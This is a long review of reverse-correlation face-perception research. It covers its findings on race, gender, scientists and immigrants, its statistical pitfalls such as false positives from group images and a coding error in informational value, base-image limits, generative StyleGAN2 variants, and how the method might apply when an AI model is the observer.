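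The researchers predicted that people with friends of another race would be pictured as looking more like members of that race. As well as using raters, they measured skin brightness in each participant's image. Black men with mostly White friends were pictured with lighter skin than Black men with mostly Black friends, by 0.73 standard deviations. White men with mostly Black friends were pictured with darker skin than White men with mostly White friends, by 0.97 standard deviations. Black men with an equal mix of friends were pictured with skin almost as light as those with mostly White friends. The race of the image makers made no significant difference to skin tone. Another 120 White Americans rated facial features while trying to disregard skin tone, and most of the differences remained after the researchers controlled for skin tone.

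Kunst and colleagues expected people to picture members of their own race negatively if those members had mostly friends of the other race, but only White participants did so. Raters found White participants' average image of a White man with mostly Black friends 1.32 standard deviations less trustworthy than their image of one with mostly White friends. Black participants' average image of a Black man with mostly White friends looked 0.47 standard deviations more trustworthy than their image of one with mostly Black friends. Raters also guessed whether the men would join a Black Lives Matter march or a march to keep Confederate monuments. Their guesses differed depending on which friends the man was supposed to have, but they measure raters' impressions, not what the image makers believed or did.

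Researchers can rule out existing stereotypes by using invented groups. In *Positive Feeling, Negative Meaning*, Paulus, Rohr and colleagues (2016) gave 40 German students a sham test and told them, whatever their answers, that they had either a "focal" or a "basal" style of perception. All the students learned the same faces for each group, then chose, 400 times, the face that looked more like a "focal" person. The face in the base image was already smiling. Raters judged each student's resulting image separately. They saw more benevolent intentions in the smile when the student had been told they were "focal", but no difference in how happy the person seemed. The researchers had predicted both results.

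In *The many faces of compensation* (2024), Schmitz, Vanbeneden and Yzerbyt taught participants about two invented groups, one of which behaved more competently or more warmly than the other. People comparing two groups often compensate, judging the more competent group to be colder or the warmer group to be less competent. Each participant made 350 choices, and the average images from these choices showed compensation in how trustworthy, warm and dominant the faces looked, but not in how competent they looked. Skill and intelligence may be harder to picture in a face than physical strength, so a face-based test could miss an association that people hold.

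### Scientists, heroes and geniuses

*Picture a scientist* (2025) gives the method more opportunity for discovery, because its raters judged many traits. In the study, 20 Canadian undergraduates made 300 choices for each of four categories (scientist, hero, genius and person). The base image blended 30 men and women from four ethnic groups. The researchers averaged all the students' choices into one image per category, and 251 raters scored the four images on 19 personality traits and 10 demographic ones.

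The researchers predicted that the "scientist" face would look more White and more male than the "hero", "genius" and "person" faces. Raters did judge the "scientist" face the most White, a small-to-medium effect (f = 0.20, where 0.10 is conventionally small and 0.25 medium). They also judged the "person" face less male than each of the other three, a large effect (f = 0.48), but the reported comparisons do not show that the "scientist" face looked more male than the "hero" or "genius" face.

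The scientist unexpectedly ranked last on 18 of the 19 personality traits. Raters found the scientist less smart and less competent than both the genius and the ordinary person, although the researchers had expected the scientist to resemble the genius on traits related to intelligence and the hero on competence. *Picture a scientist* suggests that distrust of scientists during the COVID-19 pandemic may have contributed to these ratings.

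A simpler explanation is that the scientist's image looked unpleasant by chance. All 19 ratings are of the same picture, so one feature, such as a slight frown, could lower most of them together. Adding raters would make the scores for that picture more precise, but would not show how other students would picture a scientist. The researchers also did not test their explanation by measuring how much the image makers trusted scientists. The low ratings therefore only suggest a hypothesis, which another study would need to test with new image makers.

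### The generic "person"

Reverse correlation contradicts language-based measures most clearly for the word "person". Research on language suggests that people think of a typical person as a man. In online texts, words for people in general appear in contexts more similar to those of words for men than of words for women. When one study asked participants to name a typical person, almost all the men and half of the women named a man.

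Kunst, Juettemeier and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of gender bias in the mental imagery of faces*, preregistered the prediction that they would find the same bias in faces. They recruited 645 students in China, Ghana, Norway, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States, countries that differ widely in gender equality. Each student chose the face that looked more like a typical person 300 times. The base image was a blend of White men's and women's faces.

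The images leaned female in every country. The reported test statistic implies that an automatic face classifier labelled 608 of the 645 images as women and 37 as men. On a continuous measure, the images also resembled the average woman's face more than the average man's, by 0.62 standard deviations. Forty American raters judged the images from each country to be more female than the noisy pictures the students had chosen from.

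Neither hostile sexism, nor a belief that men should be more central to society, nor having more male friends and acquaintances predicted how male or female a student's image looked. This makes it less likely that students chose female faces to appear unprejudiced, because those with openly sexist views should have felt less need to do so. In the human ratings, women's images shifted slightly further towards female than men's (0.73 points compared with 0.47 on an 11-point scale).

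Kunst and colleagues checked several technical explanations. The classifier correctly labelled every noisy version of a clearly male or clearly female face, and differences in contrast did not account for the result. But the images' informational value averaged 0.65, well below 1.96, the usual threshold for distinguishing an image from one produced by random choices. Many students may have chosen more or less at random because they did not associate "person" with either gender.

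The human ratings also suggest a much weaker lean than the classifier's labels do. Raters gave the noisy base faces an average of 4.95 on a scale with a midpoint of 6, where lower scores meant more male. A shift of about half a point towards female still leaves the average image slightly on the male side. The classifier's labels and the human ratings correlated at only 0.22.

For the follow-up, 115 American students each made 150 choices for "person", then 150 each for "woman" and "man". Kunst and colleagues removed the base face from the resulting images and compared the noise patterns. The pattern for "person" correlated with the pattern for "woman" at 0.07 and with the pattern for "man" at 0.01. The difference was significant, though low correlations are expected with so few trials. It came almost entirely from the female students, whose correlations were 0.12 with "woman" and −0.01 with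 "man", compared with 0.03 and 0.02 for the male students.

Kunst and colleagues argue that the base image is an unlikely explanation because all three categories in the follow-up shared it. It could still matter, because a classification image shows only how the imagined face differs from the base. If the base looked slightly male to the students, as it did to the raters, then even a student who imagined a neutral person would choose more female features. Those choices would resemble the same student's choices for "woman" more than those for "man". The base cannot easily explain why women and men differed, since both began with the same face. The two studies show that students did not picture a person as more male than the base, but they do not establish that the imagined face was female rather than neutral.

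*Picture a scientist* provides some independent support. Its raters also found the "person" image more female than the other three, although the researchers had expected a neutral face. The study used a different base image, but 16 of its 20 image makers were women, the group that produced the effect in the follow-up.

If the lean is real, people may have a male concept of a person but a more female default face. Kunst and colleagues point out that only some adult men have facial hair, whereas large eyes, which people see as feminine, are common among both women and children. Using words such as "he" and "guys" for people in general may encourage the male default. No participant did both a face task and a language task, so it is unclear whether one person can hold both defaults.

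### Group averages and individuals

Raters in the friendship study by Kunst and colleagues judged both individual and group images, so the study shows how much averaging can change the size of an effect. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between men with mostly own-race friends and men with mostly other-race friends.

| What raters judged | Individual images | Group images |
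|---|---|---|
| How African a Black man looked | 0.70 | 1.84 |
| How European a Black man looked | 0.75 | 1.54 |
| How African a White man looked | 0.43 | 1.63 |
| How European a White man looked | 0.33 | 2.31 |

The comparison is not exact, because only the ratings of individual images excluded the effect of skin tone. Even so, the large effects for group images describe how clearly a few averaged pictures differ, and do not mean that almost every participant imagined these differences.

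A group's average image may also represent only some of its members. In *Mapping varied mental representations*, Martinez and Todorov had 1,002 people in Texas and California each make 300 choices of the face that looked more like an "illegal immigrant" or an "undocumented immigrant". When the researchers averaged the images by state, label or political orientation, they saw a similar dark-skinned face for every group except the 30 most liberal participants.

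Martinez and Todorov then grouped participants whose noise patterns were similar, without using any information about their views. The largest of the five clusters contained 38% of participants. Raters found its average face somewhat dangerous (5.8 on a nine-point scale), and most classified it as Black. Averaging all participants together had hidden a second face, which came from a cluster with 22% of participants. This face was lighter-skinned, and raters found it very American (7.0) and not dangerous (3.8).

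Contrary to expectation, the clusters did not reliably differ in attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, party, 2016 presidential vote or the label used in the task. In the more robust of two analyses, the only significant predictor was how many unauthorised immigrants people thought lived in their neighbourhood. Those who gave higher estimates were more likely to be in the cluster with the non-threatening face.

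Martinez and Todorov found these clusters without having predicted them, so the clusters need confirmation. A clustering program will divide even random noise into groups, and averaging similar noise patterns will give each group a distinct face. The researchers' models also did poorly at predicting which cluster a new participant belonged to, and the researchers do not assume that the five clusters exist outside their sample. Their results show that one average can hide different images, but do not establish how many different images people have.

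The studies therefore support claims about the average tendencies of groups more strongly than claims about individuals. The immigrant and friendship experiments found the predicted differences even when each person's image was analysed separately. But no study here shows that one person's image can diagnose that person's prejudice, and the evidence for any link between image and prejudice is mixed. The evidence that the method can discover unexpected stereotypes is also weaker than the evidence that it can confirm predicted ones. The incompetent-looking scientist and the clusters of immigrant faces still need replication with new image makers. The tendency for images of a "person" to look female appeared in three samples but may partly reflect the base image.

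## Tests of the method: false positives, base images and reliability

Two-phase experiments sample two groups of people, the image makers and the raters. The usual analysis allows for chance variation among the raters but not among the image makers, so a chance pattern in the noise can produce a statistically significant result.

### Why two-phase studies produce false positives

Suppose 100 people all picture nurses in the same way. A researcher divides them at random into two groups of 50 and averages each group's choices into one image. The two images will differ, because people guess on many trials and the noise never cancels out completely. The mouth in one image might curve slightly upwards by chance.

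The researcher then asks 100 raters to rate how warm each face looks on a seven-point scale. On average they score one face 0.3 points higher, and this difference has a standard deviation of 1 point across raters. The standard error is 1/√100, or 0.1, so the difference is three standard errors from zero. This result looks like strong evidence that the two groups picture nurses differently, although they do not.

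The raters are right that the two pictures differ. But the researcher wants to know about the image makers, and has only one picture from each group of them. Recruiting more raters makes the problem worse, because the test then detects smaller accidental differences. Let s be the standard deviation of the chance difference between two group images, in units of the standard deviation across raters. If m raters judge both images, the test statistic has a variance of 1 + ms² instead of 1. With s = 0.2, a test that should give 5% false positives gives many more:

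| Raters | False positives |
|---|---|
| 25 | 17% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 400 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 76% |

About half of these results will be in the direction the researcher predicted. New raters will often confirm them, because they see the same two pictures.

The size of s depends partly on how researchers display the images. Averaging 50 people's patterns makes accidental features about seven times fainter. Many researchers then stretch the average pattern until it fills the brightness range of the base image, which makes a faint accidental feature as visible as a strong preference. In *Introducing the brief reverse correlation*, Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2024) call this scaling suboptimal, but say it is common because the alternative is choosing a scaling constant arbitrarily.

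Cone, Brown-Iannuzzi, Lei and Dotsch demonstrated the inflation of false positives in 2021. Dotsch and Brown-Iannuzzi had led the studies of Moroccan faces and welfare recipients. According to Schmitz and colleagues, the four estimated that about 66% of past studies might have an inflated risk of error, which does not mean that their findings are false. The share may be higher in research on social groups. In *The Mind’s “Aye”?*, Axt, Siemers and colleagues reviewed 32 such studies and found that 91% had used group images.

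The remedy is to make a separate image for each participant, have raters judge those, and analyse the ratings with a mixed model, a regression that treats both raters and image makers as samples. For m raters who judge images from n people in each of two conditions, the squared standard error is roughly

(variance across raters)/m + 2 × (variance across images)/n

Adding raters reduces only the first term, so the researcher has to recruit more image makers to reduce the second. Each rater can judge just a sample of the images. In the second experiment by Schmitz and colleagues, each of 252 raters judged 88 individual images drawn at random from a much larger set. The researchers had calculated that about 60 image makers per condition and 150 raters would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

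*De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations*, a study of how people picture autistic men and women, took this approach. It made 527 individual images, divided the rating among 573 students, and presented group images only as illustrations. Individual images are much noisier, however, so raters see smaller differences between conditions. One compromise is to average the choices of small batches of participants, which gives several moderately clear images per condition.

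Researchers who have used group images can look for supporting evidence. *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations*, which examines how people living abroad picture the locals, compared the images pixel by pixel. In two of its three studies, the similarities between images matched both the predictions and the ratings. The match was weaker in the other study, but a combined analysis of all three supported the predictions. The pixel comparison alone is weak evidence, because one accidental feature can change both the pixels and the ratings. Such a feature is unlikely to recur with new image makers, so the repetition with new makers is stronger evidence.

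### Informational value

Individual images solve the problem only if they contain more than noise. Raters are poor judges of this because, as Brinkman and colleagues point out, they may see meaning in pure noise and will score a male face differently among female faces than among other male faces. Informational value measures the strength of an image without raters.

The calculation starts from the length of the average noise pattern, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The average is longer when a participant keeps choosing similar patterns, because unrelated patterns mostly cancel each other out.

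To find out how long an average from random choices would be, the researcher simulates a participant who picks one picture at random on every trial. The simulation must use the same pairs and the same number of trials as the real task. Repeating it 10,000 times gives a reference distribution, and the score is

informational value = (observed length − median simulated length) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the simulated lengths from their median. For a bell curve, multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so researchers can read the score like a z-score. The usual threshold is 1.96.

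Brinkman and colleagues tested the measure on simulated participants who tried to pick the brighter of two noise patterns but answered some trials at random. However, their computer code did not match their formula. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on “Quantifying the informational value of classification images”*, found that it left out the constant 1.4826 and used a different definition of length. The second error made almost no difference, but the first inflated every score by about half. They repeated the simulation both ways, with 1,000 trials per participant:

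| Trials answered at random | Images above 1.96, original code | Images above 1.96, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 62.5% | 97% | 88% |
| 75% | 55% | 30% |
| 87.5% | 13% | 3% |
| 100% | 4% | 0.6% |

The corrected measure almost never accepts a random image, but it also rejects more of the images that contain some signal. A researcher who wants a false-positive rate of exactly 5% could instead accept any image longer than 95% of the simulated ones.

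The error also affects published results from human participants. Brinkman and colleagues had 62 students in a laboratory and 89 people online each choose the more male or more female face 1,000 times. They reported that 68% of the laboratory images and 54% of the online images passed the threshold of 1.96. Because the code inflated the scores, these are actually the percentages of images that scored above about 1.3, and fewer would pass at 1.96. The average scores, reported as 3.9 in the laboratory and 2.9 online, would fall to about 2.6 and 2.0. Male and female faces differ in obvious ways, so images of subtler social categories will probably score lower. In the experiments by Schmitz and colleagues, Americans chose the most Chinese-looking face, and the average score was below 1.96 in every condition.

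A participant may score low because they stopped paying attention or because they have no definite picture of the category, in which case a weak image is accurate. A high score shows only that the choices were consistent. The simulated participants passed easily by choosing the brighter pattern, without using any social category. A researcher therefore needs further evidence that a strong image reflects the category named in the question.

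### The reliability of individual images

An image that reflects more than chance should reappear when the same person repeats the task. Brinkman and colleagues invited some online participants back after three to five days and compared the two images from each of 67 people. Informational value explained 63% of the variation in how closely the two images matched, and 36% of the variation in how masculine or feminine other participants found the images. So the measure identifies the more repeatable images, despite the error in its scale.

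Individual images can also be weak. *Reverse correlating trustworthy faces in young and older adults* found no statistically significant pixels in any individual image, using a strict test that corrected for searching 4,275 pixels. The researchers then checked whether individual images resembled the average for their group in regions where the group averages were significant. In one condition with 31 people, the agreement was real but modest. The mean correlation was 0.33, but because each person's image was part of the average, even 31 unrelated images would correlate with their own average at about 0.18.

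Asking for more choices helps only up to a point, because people lose concentration. Brinkman and colleagues estimated from simulations that a typical participant answered at random on 50% to 75% of trials. The coding error does not undermine this estimate, because it inflated the real and simulated scores alike. A longer task can even make a signal harder to detect. In the researchers' example, people pay attention for 150 trials and guess afterwards. A 300-trial task then detects their signal almost every time, but a 500-trial task detects it only about three times in four. In the real data, going beyond 500 trials helped less online than in the laboratory. The researchers recommend at least 500 trials, and suggest that online studies recruit more people instead of going far beyond that number.

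Researchers can also check for careless participants. In *Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces*, Kevane and Koopmann-Holm (2021) used 12 studies, with participants from several countries and five base faces, to develop checks for changes over the course of the task, signs that participants are not following the instructions, and pairs of pictures that hardly differ. One warning sign is a long run of choices on the same side of the screen. If the two sides are equally likely to be chosen, a 1,000-trial task has only about a one in 1,000 chance of containing a run of 20 or more. Schmitz and colleagues note that such checks can remove bad data but do not ensure that the remaining images are good. Excluding people because they disagree with the majority would be riskier, since they may picture the group differently.

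The order of the trials matters most when all participants see the same sequence. If their attention fades, the last pairs contribute less to every participant's image, and averaging over more participants does not correct this.

Showing everyone the same noise also limits the accuracy of group images. In their first experiment, Schmitz and colleagues used the same 360 pairs for everyone who did the ordinary two-face task. That is too few patterns to determine the 4,092 numbers in the usual noise. Under the linear model, with internal noise equal to external noise, even an unlimited number of people with identical templates would produce an average image that correlates with the template at only about 0.28. The earlier estimate of 0.86 for 46 people picturing managers assumed that each person saw different noise. If they all saw the same 770 pairs, it would be about 0.38.

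Agreement between two samples can be misleading if both judged the same noise patterns. Brinkman and colleagues compared group images from a laboratory sample and an online sample, and found correlations of 0.84 for male faces and 0.87 for female faces. This is good evidence that different people make similar choices, but the samples shared noise patterns, so any errors due to those patterns would appear in both images and raise the correlation. Generating new noise for each participant avoids the problem, although it makes individual participants harder to compare.

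### Showing more faces at a time

Schmitz and colleagues tried to get better images from shorter tasks by showing 12 or 20 noisy faces on each trial instead of two. A larger set is more likely to include a face that resembles what the participant has in mind. In their first experiment, 66 people each saw 720 faces, as 360 pairs, 60 sets of 12 or 36 sets of 20. The pairs took 10.8 minutes on average and the larger sets took between five and six. Ratings of how Chinese the individual images looked did not differ significantly between the three formats.

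The second experiment had 300 image makers. Raters scored individual images produced in about ten minutes at 2.92 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the makers chose from larger sets, and at 2.31 when they chose from pairs. Informational value, however, did not differ significantly between the methods after equal time. It was higher for the larger sets after the same number of trials (1.07 compared with 0.54) and lower after the same number of faces (0.80 compared with 1.22).

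The linear model explains why the result depends on whether the comparison is per trial or per face. For a perfectly consistent observer, the best of 12 faces, made from six mirrored pairs, matches the template about twice as strongly as the better of two. One 12-face trial is therefore worth about four two-face trials. But the same 12 faces could have filled six two-face trials, so the larger sets give less information per face.

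The ratings are harder to explain, because raters preferred the images from larger sets even when the total number of faces was equal. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that the two measures may respond to different parts of the image. For example, most of the consistent signal might lie around the jaw, while raters look mainly at the eyes. The larger sets save people time, but their advantage is less clear for an AI model if its cost depends mainly on how many pictures it processes.

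### What the base image leaves out

A base image makes the task feasible for people, but also restricts the result. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, a classification image can be only as clear as the pictures used to make it. The noise adds light and dark patches to a fixed grey face. It can suggest a smile or a heavier brow, but can't add a headscarf, coloured hair or a different camera angle.

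Many studies use an average White male face as the base image, even when they ask about another group. Schmitz and colleagues made one of their base images from six White men, although the task was to find Chinese-looking faces. The immigrant study also used a White man's face as its base. Because a classification image shows how the imagined face differs from the base, using a White male base can make different groups look more alike than people imagine them to be.

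Suppose people picture one group as dark-skinned and older than average, and another as equally dark-skinned but younger than average. With a light-skinned base image of average age, both classification images mainly show darker skin. If each differs from the base three times as much in skin tone as in age, the two patterns of difference correlate at 0.8. With a base image that already has the right skin tone, the classification images differ from the base only in age, in exactly opposite directions. A researcher using only the light-skinned base might conclude that people hardly distinguish between the groups.

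A forced choice also does not measure how far the imagined face is from the base. If skin tone were all that mattered, a consistent observer would choose the darker face on every trial, whether the imagined face was one shade darker than the base or ten. Using the same base for two categories therefore does not entirely cancel its influence, because the category closer to the base can produce as strong an image as the one further away.

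Some researchers match the base image to the people in question, as Kunst and colleagues did in their friendship experiments. *Culture-free perceptual invariant for trustworthiness*, a study of French and Chinese participants, used different prototype faces depending on descent. Matching suits questions about differences within a group, such as which Chinese faces look trustworthy, but not questions about which features make a face look Chinese, because the matched base image already has many of those features.

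A base image that blends the faces of men and women from several groups avoids favouring any one of them, but it still has a particular skin tone and apparent age. The most informative approach is to repeat the task with several base images. A feature that appears with every base image is more likely to be part of the observer's idea of the category than one that changes with the base, which needs a separate explanation.

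### Does the method reach beliefs that people would not report?

Researchers often justify reverse correlation by saying it captures associations people cannot or will not state. Axt and colleagues tested how often ordinary questions would lead to the same conclusions. From 913 database records, they selected 23 papers on real social groups, containing 32 studies and 148 analyses. Only 13% of the original studies included a comparable self-report question.

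The researchers converted each analysis into a direct question and put the questions to 3,441 people online. For the study of managers and nursery teachers, for example, the new participants said how warm they considered each group. The samples were large enough to detect effects of the original size in nearly every case.

Self-report and reverse correlation led to the same conclusion in 82 of the 148 analyses (55%). Effect sizes from the two methods were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.06. When Axt and colleagues left out two unusual papers, the correlation rose to 0.21. One of those papers was about infected people, whom participants may have seen differently after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

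The other paper had compared images of religious people and atheists. Raters had found the religious face much more trustworthy and less hostile. But when Axt and colleagues asked directly, respondents described religious people as more hostile and less trustworthy than atheists. In a second survey with a different design, 6 of the 12 original results also reversed. These reversals don't necessarily mean that people are hiding a belief, because people can believe that a group's members look pleasant but are not. In a further survey of 54 people, 76% agreed that religious people may look kind without being so.

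Axt and colleagues tested whether the two methods disagreed because people were reluctant to admit prejudice, in which case disagreements should be most common on sensitive topics. They asked 53 people how offensive it would be to admit each belief, 59 others how easily they could imagine the groups, and 60 more how surprising they would find each result. The methods did disagree more often on sensitive topics. But when the analysis included all three ratings, only surprise still predicted disagreement, and unsurprising findings were more likely to appear in both methods.

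This does not rule out a role for sensitivity, because the more sensitive findings also tended to be more surprising, and the estimate was imprecise. But some surprising results may fail to appear in self-report because they are false positives, which need not match common beliefs. The widespread use of group images makes this a serious possibility. The original effects were also larger, with a median correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.24 for self-report, as one would expect if group images exaggerate differences.

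Disagreement between the methods is therefore not in itself evidence of a hidden belief. Stronger evidence would come from having the same people complete both tasks and finding that their individual images predicted something their stated beliefs did not, such as whom they chose to hire.

It is also unclear how much control participants have over their images. They know which group they are judging, but they do not see the average of their choices and are not told which traits the raters will judge. Axt and colleagues mention that participants may be unable to regulate their answers as they can on a questionnaire, or may not understand how researchers will use them, but their study did not test this.

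Participants can deliberately choose the friendlier face. If someone did so on 40% of trials and followed a hostile stereotype on the rest, the resulting image would mix the two patterns, and the friendly features might hide the hostile ones. Researchers could measure this effect by asking some participants to make the group look as good as possible. If this changed their images a great deal, the task would offer little protection against people who want to appear unprejudiced.

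### Which problems remain when the observer is a model

When the observer is a model, researchers can skip the second phase by estimating a template from one set of pairs and testing whether it predicts the model's choices on new pairs with fresh noise. If the model chose at random, the template would predict no better than chance, even if the image looked striking. Researchers who also want to know how the image looks to people should repeat the whole experiment with new noise, perhaps 20 times per category, and have raters judge all the images. Showing many raters only one image per category would inflate false positives, as it does when the observers are human.

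Boredom is not a concern when models replace human participants, and researchers can use new noise on every trial. But a model's consistent answers may have nothing to do with the social category. If it always chooses the brighter or sharper picture, the resulting image will have a very high informational value. As a control, researchers can show the same pairs with other questions, such as which picture looks more like a person or which is brighter. A pattern that appears for every question comes from how the model generally chooses between noisy pictures.

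The base image limits a model's results in the same way it limits a person's. But a model can repeat the task with dozens of base faces, while few people would sit through thousands of trials for each one.

Comparing the method with self-report is also easier, because a researcher can give the same model the direct question and the choice task in separate sessions, so that neither answer influences the other. This removes the differences between samples that complicated the comparison by Axt and colleagues. Disagreement between the two results would still have several possible explanations. For example, as with the religious faces, a model could associate a group with a certain appearance without attributing to its members the character that appearance suggests.

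A model may also recognise the purpose of the task from the combination of two noisy faces and the name of a social group, since a model trained on psychology papers may have learned what such experiments measure. Developers may also have trained it to avoid judging people by their appearance. Researchers can test whether a model is able to adjust its choices by instructing it to make the group look good or bad and measuring how much the image changes. A large change would show that it can, but not that it does so without being instructed.

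## Realistic faces and adaptive sampling: newer versions used with people

Pixel noise over one base image gives weak pictures of individuals, and it can add only features that light and dark patches can form. To avoid these limits, some researchers replace the noise with faces from an image generator, and others use the participant's earlier answers to choose each new face.

### From pixel noise to generated faces

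Vondrick and colleagues took an early step in this direction by using random points in a machine-vision feature space. Unlike random pixels, these points turn into pictures with edges, shapes and patches of colour. The average of the pictures that online workers took for cars showed a vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky.

The researchers then used these templates to search real photographs. The television template scored 23.8% on average precision, a measure of how well it ranked photographs with the object above those without it, compared with 2.6% for chance. The bottle template barely beat chance (6.0% against 4.5%), and the fire hydrant template often picked out people in red clothes. The features came from a network already trained on labelled photographs, which might have supplied some of the structure, but hand-designed features also produced recognisable objects.

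Daniel Albohn, Stefan Uddenberg and Alexander Todorov applied a similar idea to faces in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*. Their method, generative reverse correlation, takes its random variation from the latent space of StyleGAN2. This generator is half of a generative adversarial network, in which one model learns to make pictures that a second model cannot distinguish from real photographs. A table of 18 × 512 numbers describes each face.

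To make each new face, the researchers averaged the tables of ten neutral faces, drawn at random from a set of 2,484, and added a little noise. Participants saw 300 such faces one at a time and sorted them into "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "neither", or into "masculine", "feminine" and "neither". For each participant, the researchers averaged the tables in each pile and computed

M = N + C × (A − B)

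where A is the average of the "trustworthy" faces, B the average of the "untrustworthy" ones and N the average of the rest. StyleGAN2 turns M into a realistic face. The constant C sets how strongly the face shows the trait, and a negative C gives its opposite.

The "neither" pile gives each participant a personal starting face, although people put only about 7% to 11% of faces there. Sorting faces one at a time also lets a participant put every face in the same pile, a problem that the two-image forced choice had solved. One of the 11 participants called every face trustworthy, which left no untrustworthy faces to subtract.

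Each table holds 9,216 numbers, more than twice as many as the usual pixel noise. If they all varied independently, the trial-budget formula predicts that the estimated template would have a correlation of only 0.14 with the true one after 300 faces. But realistic faces vary in far fewer independent ways. If 100 independent numbers captured the variation, the correlation would be 0.81, and if ten did, it would be 0.97. These figures assume a perfectly consistent participant.

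### How much the pictures differ between people

People agree much more about how masculine a face looks than about how trustworthy it looks. Albohn and colleagues had 99 people judge 120 photographs of neutral faces. Differences between faces that the judges agreed on accounted for about 60% of the reliable variation in judgements of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4% for trustworthiness. In the generative experiment, the number tables of the ten participants' final images correlated between people at 0.82 to 0.84 for masculinity and femininity, and at 0.53 to 0.54 for trustworthiness. Even the lower figures may overstate agreement, because the tables of unrelated StyleGAN2 faces can also correlate.

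In one of four larger studies that followed, participants sorted 1,000 faces and later rated images made from their own choices and from other people's. The table uses results from Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov's *Supporting Information for Individualized Models of Social Judgments and Context-Dependent Representations*. The test-retest correlation measures how consistently participants judged the faces. The last two columns show how much ratings rose for each one-unit increase in C.

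| Judgement | Test-retest correlation | Rise per step, own images | Rise per step, others' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Old | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Attractive | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Familiar | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

For age and masculinity, other people's images worked about as well as the participant's own, but for attractiveness and familiarity, participants responded significantly more strongly to their own. This is better evidence of content specific to the individual than the noise method has usually provided, because the images predicted new judgements by the same person. However, the groups of raters were small, with only 19 people for familiarity.

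In the other studies, average test-retest correlations ranged from 0.42 for trustworthiness to 0.87 for masculinity and femininity. All of these averages exclude some participants. Low values matter because an inconsistent participant can produce an unusual picture by accident. In the earliest of the four studies, participants whose trustworthy faces differed most from the others' were no less consistent than the rest, which suggested real differences in taste. But in the later studies, consistency and similarity to other people's images correlated at 0.59 for attractiveness, so some of the apparent differences in taste were probably noise.

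Albohn and colleagues recommend at least 300 faces because the final images changed little after 300 to 400. But the difference A − B kept moving towards its final value throughout the 1,000 trials. The images look more stable partly because they include N. Comparing earlier results with the final one also overstates stability, because the final result includes the earlier trials. Even with random choices, the difference after 300 trials would correlate at about 0.55 with the difference after 1,000.

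The resulting faces can vary widely between participants. Chicago Booth's *Do You Look Trustworthy?* describes one participant's trustworthy person as a smiling, middle-aged White woman with big eyes, and another's as an older, rather stoic-looking Asian woman. It also matters what the person is being trusted to do. As faces became more like someone participants would trust to fix their car, raters became less willing to trust that person with a child. A single question about "trustworthy" faces may therefore mix several ideas of trustworthiness.

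Researchers who want only the shared impression can collect ratings from many people. In *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) gathered just over a million ratings of about 1,000 generated faces on 34 attributes. They fitted a linear equation that predicts the average rating from the numbers describing the face. For most attributes, it explained between half and four-fifths of the variation among faces left out of the fitting. Ten dimensions gave most of this accuracy, which helps explain why a few hundred faces can work in generative reverse correlation. The weights are also directions in the latent space, so researchers can use them to make any face look more or less trustworthy. The weights describe the average impressions of raters who were mostly White North Americans.

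### Mental illness and the "typical" person

*Hyper-realistic reverse correlation of mental illness representations* (Munupatrula, Albohn and colleagues, 2026) used generative reverse correlation to find out how people picture someone with a mental illness. The 420 participants read a description of bipolar disorder, generalised anxiety disorder, major depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They then sorted 300 faces by whether the person seemed to have the condition, seemed not to have it, or was hard to judge.

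The researchers compared each resulting direction in the latent space with the directions Peterson and colleagues had found for other attributes. For all four conditions, the imagined face looked less healthy, less trustworthy, less attractive and more masculine. The anxiety and PTSD faces also looked older, and the PTSD face looked more dominant and darker-skinned.

These may not be separate stereotypes. In the ratings collected by Peterson and colleagues, dominance and trustworthiness correlated at −0.81, so a face changed to look more dominant will usually also look less trustworthy. *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* raises the more general concern that a model fitted to one judgement of faces may have learned a correlated one.

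Munupatrula and colleagues expected participants' scores on a mental-illness stigma scale to be related to their images, but found no systematic relationship. They suggest that stigmatising beliefs may not drive the visual stereotype. But, as in the study of immigrant faces, participants might know a stereotype without endorsing it, or their images might be too noisy to show a link.

Changing the stimuli can reverse a finding. Using pixel noise, Kunst and colleagues found that people's images of a typical person leaned female. In 2026, *A Consistent but Highly Varied Androcentric Bias in the Visual Representation* reported two studies of the same question using generative reverse correlation. At the group level, the typical person looked like a man, consistent with research on language. Individuals varied greatly, both in their images and in their direct judgements of how typical a face was.

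The new result fits the suspicion that the slightly male-looking base image had made the earlier pictures look more female, but doesn't prove it, because the participants, the task and the faces all differed. "Typical" was also one of the few attributes that Peterson and colleagues could not predict well, as one would expect if people disagree about it.

### How the generator leaks into the result

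A participant's image can reflect the generator's typical face and the correlations between features in the faces it produces. StyleGAN2 was trained on online portraits, in which most people smile. Albohn and colleagues found that when the pool of faces contained too many smiles, the faces in the final images also smiled too much, so they built their early stimuli from neutral photographs.

For their later studies, the researchers trained StyleGAN2 further on 47,724 neutral or nearly neutral faces. They generated 30,000 images each with the original and new versions, then ran them through a program that classifies emotions. It labelled most of the original version's faces as happy and most of the new version's as neutral. The same program had helped select the training photographs, so this check was not fully independent.

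In the 2022 experiment, the resulting images of very trustworthy faces had toothy smiles, even though participants had sorted only neutral faces. The researchers infer that people respond to faint resemblances to a smile, and Chicago Booth's account attributes the emotion in such images entirely to participants' preconceptions. But setting C to 8 takes the image far beyond the faces that participants sorted. A participant may have preferred a slightly upturned mouth, and StyleGAN2 may have turned it into a toothy smile because it was trained on smiling portraits.

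Correlated features are harder to handle. Suppose smiling and looking female correlate at 0.4 in the pool, and a participant sorts the faces by their smiles alone. If half the faces go into each pile, the two piles differ by about 1.6 standard deviations in smiling. They also differ by 0.4 × 1.6, or about 0.64 standard deviations, in how female the faces look. The final image therefore looks more female, although the participant ignored gender. Subtracting the averages cannot remove this effect, because the correlation produces the difference.

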